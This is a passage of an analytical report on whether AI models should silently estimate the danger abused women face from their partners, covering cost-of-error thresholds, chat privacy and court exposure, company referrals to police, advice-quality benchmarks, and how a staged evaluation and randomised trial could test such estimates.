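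*M* includes only the harm that acting would have prevented. If a warning would save one in every 100 women whose partners would otherwise kill them, *M* is a hundredth of the harm of a death. So even though a death is far worse than a needless warning, it doesn't follow that the assistant should always act.

The harm of a false alarm can be expressed as lost time. Suppose a woman of 35 would otherwise live another 45 years. If an action were certain to prevent her killing, the assistant should take it for everybody if a false alarm did less harm than losing about four days of life, and for high scorers alone if the harm was between four and 37 days. If the action would prevent only one killing in 100, those limits shrink to about 57 minutes and nine hours. This measure is crude because it treats an hour of terror like any other hour, and it ignores every benefit except preventing a killing.

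### From naming choking to calling the police

Telling a user that choking is a danger sign has very little downside and, as in the simplest mixed design, requires no score. The same sentence would be appropriate for the woman in the example whether her total was 2 or 15.

Offering an advocate takes almost as little time, perhaps ten seconds to read a number and a line about what advocates do. By the measure above, the offer is worth making to everybody even if it would prevent only one killing in 10,000, because the limit is then about 34 seconds. An assistant that mentioned advocates only to people it judged to be in danger would save its other users those ten seconds at the risk of missing someone in danger. The calculation changes if the advocates are overwhelmed, though a hotline could then ask the danger questions itself to decide whom to answer first.

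Asking danger questions takes time and can be upsetting. If asking would prevent one killing in 1,000, it would be worth about six minutes of everybody's time and up to 53 minutes for high scorers. On these numbers, an assistant could offer five questions to everyone who discloses abuse and suggest a longer assessment to those with worrying answers. A score based on the answers a woman chose to give would help decide when to suggest the longer assessment. The case for using a silent estimate to decide who gets the five questions is weak, because they are quick enough to offer to everyone.

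A silent estimate is most likely to help with the tone and order of the reply. The assistant could answer the question about jealousy and add a line about safety, or it could put the danger first and press her to call someone today. Pressing her has a bigger downside than adding a line, because she may feel ignored and leave the conversation, but a much smaller one than moving house. When the downside is moderate like this, a score can change the decision. But a model's guess from a few sentences may not be as informative as a Danger Assessment score.

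Urging a woman to leave could easily harm her by the equivalent of weeks or months, through lost income, a child's change of school and nights in a shelter. For women who score 7 or more, the limit of 37 days would often rule out urging them to leave. For the small group in "extreme danger" on the weighted version, the limit would rise to between five and eight months, so a high enough score seems to justify telling a woman to leave.

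These limits rest on the assumption that leaving would certainly prevent the killing. The Danger Assessment estimates how dangerous the man is, but nobody has shown that it identifies the women who would be safer if they left. A woman could score very high because her partner would hunt her down if she left. The woman in the example has already decided to move, so she needs help moving safely more than she needs persuading. Leaving might not prevent severe assault either.

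Alerting the police or a relative takes the decision away from her. Officers who turn up unannounced may enrage the partner and then leave. Other women may also stop writing once they hear that a chat can bring the police. Safety Net's *Tech Talk 12* raises the concern that fear of surveillance may put people off seeking help. Even in the extreme danger group, at least 70 women would survive the year for each one killed, so a score can't justify an alert on its own. A message that he is outside the door with the gun might justify one, but because of what she wrote about that moment, not because of her score.

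### Cost ratios in police and court forecasting

Published forecasts of domestic violence use far smaller ratios than 445. Berk and colleagues asked the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm. The department said it was substantially worse but couldn't give a number, so the researchers tried 1, 2, 5 and 10. They settled on 5 for predicting any repeat call, partly because 1 and 2 produced too many misses and 10 produced too many false alarms. They used 10 for predicting new domestic violence offences, which are rarer and more serious.

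In *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used data from Greater Manchester and tried treating a missed attack as 5, 10 and 15 times as bad as a false alarm. They wrote that the true costs are unknown. They predicted whether a couple would have another reported incident involving injury or a sexual offence within a year, leaving out slaps and punches that left no mark. CEP's figure of 1,702 missed attacks comes from this study, so those attacks were somewhat more serious than "repeat attack" suggests. With a ratio of 10, a model using the DASH answers cut the misses to 634. Judging by the error rates, false alarms rose from about 1,200 to about 6,900.

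One way to judge these forecasts is to add up their errors at their own ratios and compare the totals with having no forecast at all. Counting each false alarm as 1:

| Forecast | Cost of a miss | Model's total | Flag everybody | Flag nobody |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Los Angeles, any repeat call | 5 | 442 | 407 | 550 |
| Los Angeles, new domestic violence offence | 10 | 296 | 487 | 290 |
| Greater Manchester, injury or sexual offence | 10 | About 13,200 | 14,286 | 19,170 |

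The Los Angeles figures use the researchers' more cautious estimates, from households they left out when building each model. On those estimates, neither Los Angeles model beat the better of the two blanket policies. The margins are small, and there were only 29 new offences, so one or two more correct forecasts of these would have changed that result. The Manchester model beat flagging everybody by about 7%. The officers' DASH grades would have cost about 18,200, much worse than flagging everybody and only slightly better than flagging nobody. These are respectable models that used far more facts than a chat message contains, yet they did little or no better than treating everyone alike.

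A developer can't simply copy a ratio of 10 from this work. With that ratio, an assistant would act only when the chance of harm exceeded one in 11. No Danger Assessment score corresponds to a chance of being killed anywhere near that high, so the assistant would never act to prevent a killing. For severe assault among women like those in RAVE, the assistant would act for everyone at a ratio of 10, but only for women in the two upper levels at a ratio of 5.

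Who is harmed by a false alarm also depends on the setting. Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016), in *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence*, studied decisions about whether to release people after an arrest. Many of those involved thought that releasing someone who goes on to commit a brutal attack is far worse than needlessly detaining someone harmless. A false alarm there harms the accused person, whereas one raised by an assistant mostly harms the woman it is trying to help. She knows much better than a developer how much she would mind a false alarm, but an assistant that estimates the danger silently gives her no chance to say so.

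### Phones, stored chats and courts

Writing the estimate down can cause harm whether or not it is right. If a partner reads the woman's phone, as the boyfriend in the example does, he may find the reply. An assistant that matched its urgency to the danger would put its most alarming replies on the phones of women with the most dangerous partners.

Services for abused people have dealt for years with the risk that an abuser will see what someone reads or writes online. The web page for NNEDV's *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025) has a button for leaving the site at once and advises people with monitored devices to consider clearing their browser history. NNEDV's *Chat with Survivors* (2019) explains that advocates can set up a web chat to erase its history as soon as the conversation ends. A general-purpose assistant usually keeps past chats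 in a list, which most people find convenient but which is dangerous for someone whose abuser checks her device.

Deleting a chat may not remove it from the company's servers. In 2025, a court order in the *New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI made the company keep deleted and "temporary" chats. Tech Policy Press' *For Survivors Using Chatbots, Delete Doesn’t Always Mean Deleted* warned that this put survivors of domestic violence and stalking at particular risk. The lawsuit had nothing to do with survivors, so a woman deciding whether to confide in ChatGPT could hardly have foreseen the order.

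Advocates must follow strict confidentiality rules that don't apply to chatbots. Federal law bars advocates at Next Step, a US domestic violence service, from even confirming that they know someone without that person's clear consent (*Considerations of using AI chatbots for Domestic Violence Support*). OpenAI's policy for government requests (2026) is to disclose user data in response to valid legal process, or when the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

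In a custody case, an abusive partner could ask the court to make the user hand over her chats. Her own words might hurt her case, and the AI's rating of the danger could hurt it further. His lawyer could use a low rating to argue that she had exaggerated, or a high one to ask why she had kept the children in the house. If the company stores the rating without telling her, she could first learn of it in court.

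### When companies contact the police or relatives

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations for signs of violence, and trained staff then read them in context. More serious cases go to a deeper investigation that rates the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and it may do so even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a time.

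This is hidden danger triage, but it screens for users who may attack someone. OpenAI doesn't explain what its reviewers would do about a user whose partner may attack her. Under these rules, an abuser who typed out his plans could prompt a call to the police, while a woman who described his threats might get only the assistant's reply.

An abused woman's own messages could also trigger the system. Frightened people sometimes write that they want their partner dead. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. A poorly designed classifier could mistake a woman's nightly messages about her partner's violence for a fixation, and she could lose the assistant while she was relying on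 it.

It is hard to tell how often such mistakes happen. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for that figure. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027, and a useful one would include how many referrals were mistaken.

Anthropic also contacts the police. A Florida woman was arrested at her home after the company reported a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary (Brinsa, 2026, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*). Six weeks earlier, a man in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He later said he was joking.

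Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for these decisions, but doesn't think the company should have stayed quiet in either case. The San Francisco man wrote on a Friday, and Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday. A review that slow would not help a woman whose partner is on his way home.

OpenAI has different rules for self-harm. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, the company doesn't automatically refer these cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It may notify the parents of a teenager with a linked account if reviewers see signs of acute distress. Adults can choose one other adult for the company to notify, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. If the monitoring system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may contact this person, then a small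 team reviews the case.

A developer could extend this to partner violence. The user would agree in advance, choose the contact and get a warning before any message went out, which avoids many of the problems with a secret alert. But a controlling man who already reads his girlfriend's phone could insist that she choose him as the contact.

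## What evaluation would show that an assistant can do this

Researchers have tested the advice that assistants give abused people, but nobody has tested whether an assistant can tell which partners will kill or seriously injure someone. A developer could easily present good results on advice as evidence that an assistant can judge danger, which those tests don't measure.

### Tests of advice

Prakash and colleagues ran the most detailed expert study. They put their 193 questions about technology and abuse to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Ruth and Aimee, in versions from 2024 and 2025. Two researchers checked 268 of the replies against guidance from organisations that support survivors. They found that 81% of these replies were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and that 60% lacked critical safety warnings. Some replies recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address but does not stop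 spyware, to people whose phones might contain spyware. Many failed to mention that removing an abuser's access can make him more dangerous.

The standard was demanding, since leaving out one important fact made a reply incomplete. The researchers also surveyed 114 survivors, and some of them noticed faults. Their comments mentioned fear that following the advice would make the abuser retaliate 72 times, and doubts about whether a solution was reliable 54 times. But the survivors' ratings poorly predicted the experts' judgments. They gave Aimee's replies the highest average rating for confidence in following them, yet experts had judged 74% of those replies unsafe, the worst result of the four. Survivors rated the 22 replies that experts considered faultless about the same as the others. Twenty-two is a small sample, but the result is a reason to doubt that user satisfaction, such as the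 78% who found Ruth helpful in the Hotline's pilot, is good evidence of safety.

Newer models do better on a more forgiving test. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate scoring list for each of 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security. The 18 models tested averaged 82%, but 14% of the replies scored below 65%. The worst failures involved domestic violence and similar dangers. Asked how to hide from an abuser, one model suggested wearing a disguise to a shop because abusers rarely go to shops at midday. HelpBench gives partial credit, so its 82% average doesn't contradict the 81% failure rate in the expert study.

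The alternatives to a chatbot aren't clearly safer. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) found damaging guidance in 19.6% of the hand-checked assistant replies, 17.3% of web pages and 13.3% of Reddit threads.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the subject of danger. It tested 125 combinations of model and settings on 200 simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Domestic violence had the lowest average score, 88.9 out of 100. Across all topics, the models averaged 99.8 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for exploring the risk, which includes asking the right questions. The researchers say they measured how well a model handles the risk a person has expressed, not whether it can predict later harm.

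Giving good advice and estimating danger accurately are separate abilities. A model could tell the woman with the jealous boyfriend exactly how to secure her phone but be unable to estimate how likely he is to kill her, or it could rank her danger correctly and then advise her to tell him she plans to move.

### Four stages of testing

It makes sense to start with the tests that put nobody at risk, because a model that fails them needn't go any further. A full programme could look like this:

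| Stage | Comparison | Measure | Failing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find danger signs in real disclosures | Trained raters | Signs missed and signs invented | More errors on choking, guns or threats than a second rater makes |
| Estimate the danger level | A full Danger Assessment given afterwards | Share of women in the two upper levels whom the model places lower | No better than a model that ignores the message and uses averages |
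| Predict severe assault | What happened by follow-up | AUC, calibration and net benefit, by subgroup and language | No better than the woman's own rating, or than treating everyone alike |
| Change the reply | Random assignment to silent estimate, open assessment or same response for all | Severe assaults and other safety outcomes | People who get graded replies are no safer |

For the first stage, at least two raters would mark each danger sign as present, absent or unmentioned. GPT found physical abuse in about 4% of the Reddit posts that Prama and colleagues used, so raters would need roughly 2,500 such posts to get 100 that mention it, and many more to get 100 that mention choking. They should also mark long conversations in which the signs are scattered. Peart and colleagues recommend adding conversations with mild remarks that aren't worrying even when taken together, to check that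 a model which notices more danger doesn't also interrupt people needlessly.

In the second stage, researchers would store the model's estimate, and a certified interviewer who hasn't seen it would take the woman through the full Danger Assessment soon afterwards. The researchers should also report how often the model declined to give an estimate, since a model that graded only the obvious cases could look very accurate. Passing would still be only modest evidence, because the Danger Assessment itself has an AUC of about 0.7 in studies that follow women forward in time, and a model that reproduced its scores perfectly would do no better.

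This test would also probably miss many of the people a silent estimate is mainly meant to help, because those who would leave if the assistant asked about danger are unlikely to complete a full Danger Assessment. A model could pass the test and still do badly on their messages.

In the third stage, researchers would contact people again after six to twelve months and ask about severe assaults. In RAVE, the US follow-up study, women's own ratings of their danger had an AUC of 0.61. If a model can't beat that, the assistant would do better to ask the woman herself. Researchers should also check the model's calibration by comparing its predicted risks with how often severe assaults follow.

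An average over all users can hide a serious failure in one group. Lyu and colleagues argue that developers should enforce a minimum standard for each language separately. In their test, the five weaker models endorsed the woman's self-blame in 49% of Hindi and Chinese replies but only 10% of English ones, although people had not separately checked that part of the scoring. If 5% of users suffer a severe assault during the follow-up, an evaluation would need 18,000 people to observe 100 such assaults in each of nine languages. Some groups will also be hard to recruit, since only 16 of the 475 original Reddit posts were by men writing about men.

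### Net benefit

A model can rank people well and still be less useful than giving everyone the same response. Net benefit is a way to compare the two:

net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × pₜ ÷ (1 − pₜ)

Here *n* is the number of people, *TP* the number of true positives (flagged people who came to harm) and *FP* the number of false positives. The threshold *pₜ* is the lowest chance of harm at which acting is worthwhile. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5% threshold, which implies that leaving a disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily. This is the same trade-off as the ratio in the decision rule above, written as a probability.

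According to *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a classifier adds value only when its net benefit is higher than that of both treating everyone and treating no one. The Danger Assessment results from RAVE show how the answer depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | False alarms that a miss is worth | Act for the two upper levels | Act for everybody | Act for nobody |
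|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.069 | 0.021 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.003 | −0.119 | 0 |

At a threshold of 20%, the net benefit of grading is 0.048 higher than that of acting for everybody. This is equivalent to identifying about five more women who will suffer a severe assault for every 100 women assessed, with no extra false alarms. At 10%, acting for everybody is slightly better than grading, and at 30%, acting for nobody is best.

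"Acting for everybody" means giving everyone a reply as strong as the one a flagged person would get. A developer who wants a milder standard reply can't calculate its value from this table, because nobody knows how much harm a milder reply prevents.

### Why a correct warning can look wrong

Suppose that an assistant flags 200 of 400 women. If it did nothing with the flags, 60 of the flagged women and 20 of the others would suffer a severe assault. These invented figures show what happens to its measured accuracy once the flags change the reply:

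| Effect of the flags | Severe assaults, flagged women | Severe assaults, other women | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 60 | 20 | 0.66 |
| They prevent half of the assaults on flagged women | 30 | 20 | 0.56 |
| They provoke 30 more assaults | 90 | 20 | 0.72 |

The assistant that prevented 30 assaults appears barely better than guessing, while the one that provoked 30, perhaps by urging women to leave without a plan, appears the most accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes both effects and warns that a fall in accuracy after people start using a model may be a sign that it is helping.

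Medicine has the same difficulty, which *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) calls the prediction paradox. When doctors act on a prediction, they change the care that the prediction was based on. One of the paper's examples is QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide who should take statins. Its developers did not account for patients who started taking statins during the study, so it estimates risk under the care that patients were getting at the time.

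Retraining can make a model worse. If women who mention choking and a gun get more help and so suffer fewer assaults, a model trained on those outcomes may underestimate the danger of choking and guns. It would then stop warning the women whom the warnings had protected. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this problem for prediction models in general.

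Researchers could avoid much of this in the third stage by recording the estimates without letting them affect the replies. Everyone would get the same full safety information, and anyone who described an immediate threat would get emergency advice. Some people will object that the researchers would not act on high estimates. That objection becomes stronger as evidence builds that the estimates are accurate.

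### The randomised comparison

The accuracy of an assistant's danger estimates doesn't measure how much harm its warnings prevent. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) found in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* that evaluations without data from an actual intervention need strong assumptions, give only a best case, or don't measure anything meaningful. Testing an assistant therefore means randomly assigning people to one that silently estimates the danger, one that assesses it openly, or one that gives everyone the same response.

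The analysis has to count every participant in their assigned group, even those who declined the danger questions or left after one message. Otherwise the results would leave out people the open assessment drove away, making it look better than it is. Researchers should also record whether a participant's partner found the conversation and whether he retaliated.

Killings are too rare to be the main outcome. At a rate of 50 killings per 100,000 abused women a year, an evaluation would have to follow 200,000 women for a year to observe 100. At the rate for England and Wales, 2.7 per 100,000, it would have to follow about 3.7 million. Even then, if the model had flagged 58 of the 100 women killed, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 68%.

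Comparing replies takes more people still. These are the approximate numbers needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one fifth, with the usual 5% significance level:

| Outcome | Rate without the change | People in each group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Killing within a year | 50 per 100,000 | 706,000 |
| Severe assault during follow-up | 5% | 6,700 |
| Severe assault during follow-up | 22%, as in RAVE | 1,300 |

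A trial with three groups would therefore need about 2.1 million women to detect a fall of one fifth in killings, but about 20,000 to detect the same fall in severe assaults at the 5% rate. If 40% dropped out, as in RAVE, the 20,000 would become about 34,000. A fall of one fifth is a lot to expect from changing a chatbot's reply. The difference between two sensible replies may be much smaller, and halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of women needed.

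### Substitute outcomes and death reviews

Severe assault is probably the best outcome to measure in place of killing, because it is a grave harm in itself. But the men who assault their partners again differ somewhat from the men who kill them, so a developer whose assistant passed this test could claim only that it predicts severe assault. Contact with an advocate is easier to count and happens sooner, but it could be a misleading measure if an assistant frightened many women into calling a hotline that was too busy to help them.

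The assistant can also change what women report. A woman who has learned that choking is dangerous may be more likely to mention it in a follow-up interview. Her group could then appear to have suffered more violence when it had suffered the same amount or less. Interviewers can reduce this problem by asking every woman about specific acts, without knowing which replies she received from the assistant.

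Researchers could also use reviews of domestic killings to test the model on past cases. If a murdered woman's messages still exist and her family agrees, researchers could cut them off at a date before the killing, mix them with messages from abused women who are still alive, and have the model estimate the danger. This would show some of the cases the model misses without waiting for anyone to die. However, many women will have left no messages, and the model's training data may include news reports about a killing. A summary written after the death would be a poor replacement because the writer knew which details turned out to matter.

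This test needs to include women who are still alive, because a model that rated everybody as in extreme danger would miss none of the murdered women. The results also need correcting for how rare killings are, as *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains for similar studies. Suppose researchers compare 100 murdered women with 400 others, and the model does as well as the original Danger Assessment with a cutoff of 7. At a threshold of 1%, the uncorrected net benefit is 0.115, which looks excellent. Corrected to the real rate of 50 killings per 100,000, it is about −0.001, which is worse than acting for nobody.

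### Recruiting people who are in danger

Prakash and colleagues took care not to expose survivors to harm. They used questions that people had already posted or that came from published research, and showed survivors only replies that a researcher had read first. They asked 1,133 people about bad experiences with technology, without mentioning abuse, and identified 141 survivors from the answers.

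That works for a survey about past abuse, but the later stages need people whose partners are dangerous now. We can't learn how an assistant performs for them from studies that exclude them for their safety, as the test of GPT-4 on past relationships did. Researchers would need to agree on a safe way and time to contact each person, use a study name that reveals nothing, and keep messages and payments from appearing where a partner might look. They should also be able to connect participants in every group with an advocate. An independent board should be able to stop the trial if one group is suffering more harm.

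Consent is difficult for the silent group because researchers can't properly hide the estimate from people who are agreeing to take part. They could tell all participants that the assistant may judge how dangerous a partner is and adjust its replies, without saying who is in which group. Some participants might then write more cautiously, or exaggerate to get help. The trial would also be testing an estimate that people had been warned about. That is a fairer way to run an assistant, but it isn't quite the silent estimate that its defenders have in mind.

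### Re-testing after an update

A trial that follows people for a year may finish after the developer has replaced the model. In *HelpBench*, most newer versions scored within three percentage points of the older ones, and some scored lower, although one Qwen model gained 16 points. A model's settings can also affect its score. In *K-Bench*, telling a model to act therapeutically lowered its risk score in 37 of 61 comparisons, and having it reason for longer lowered the score in 21 of 30. Neither change made much difference on average, so a developer can't assume that a change that seems cautious is safe.

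Repeating the whole programme every few months isn't practical. But if participants agree to let researchers keep their messages, a new model can estimate the danger from the same messages, and researchers can compare its estimates with what they already know happened. This repeats the first three stages cheaply. It can't repeat the fourth, because a new model may write different replies even if its estimates are identical, so a big change in the replies would require another trial. The stored messages would have to stay private, to protect the people who wrote them and to keep developers from training models on the test.

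### Reporting the results and setting the pass mark

*K-Bench* follows AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI. It publishes its methods and scores but keeps the test conversations private. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for prediction models in medicine, covers details such as who took part and how researchers handled missing data. A report on danger estimates should name the exact model version and instructions, and give the number of false alarms, misses and dropouts. It should also describe the help people received, because otherwise nobody can tell a wrong forecast from a warning that prevented harm.

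How well an assistant must perform depends on how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss, and a reporting standard can't determine that. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* points out that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. A woman whose partner reads her phone may want far fewer alarming replies than one who lives alone. Peart and colleagues think the people a safeguard is meant to protect can best judge which responses are helpful and which are intrusive. They also cite a study in which three psychiatrists agreed poorly about 360 chatbot replies, so asking a few experts wouldn't settle the question.

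Survivors and advocates should therefore have the main say in choosing the thresholds, before anyone sees the results. Experts still have to judge whether the advice is safe, because in the technology study, survivors' confidence had little to do with the experts' ratings. The developer shouldn't set the pass mark or run the decisive tests, because it has a product to release. A public body could run the tests instead. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has already tested companion chatbots' responses to people in suicidal crisis.
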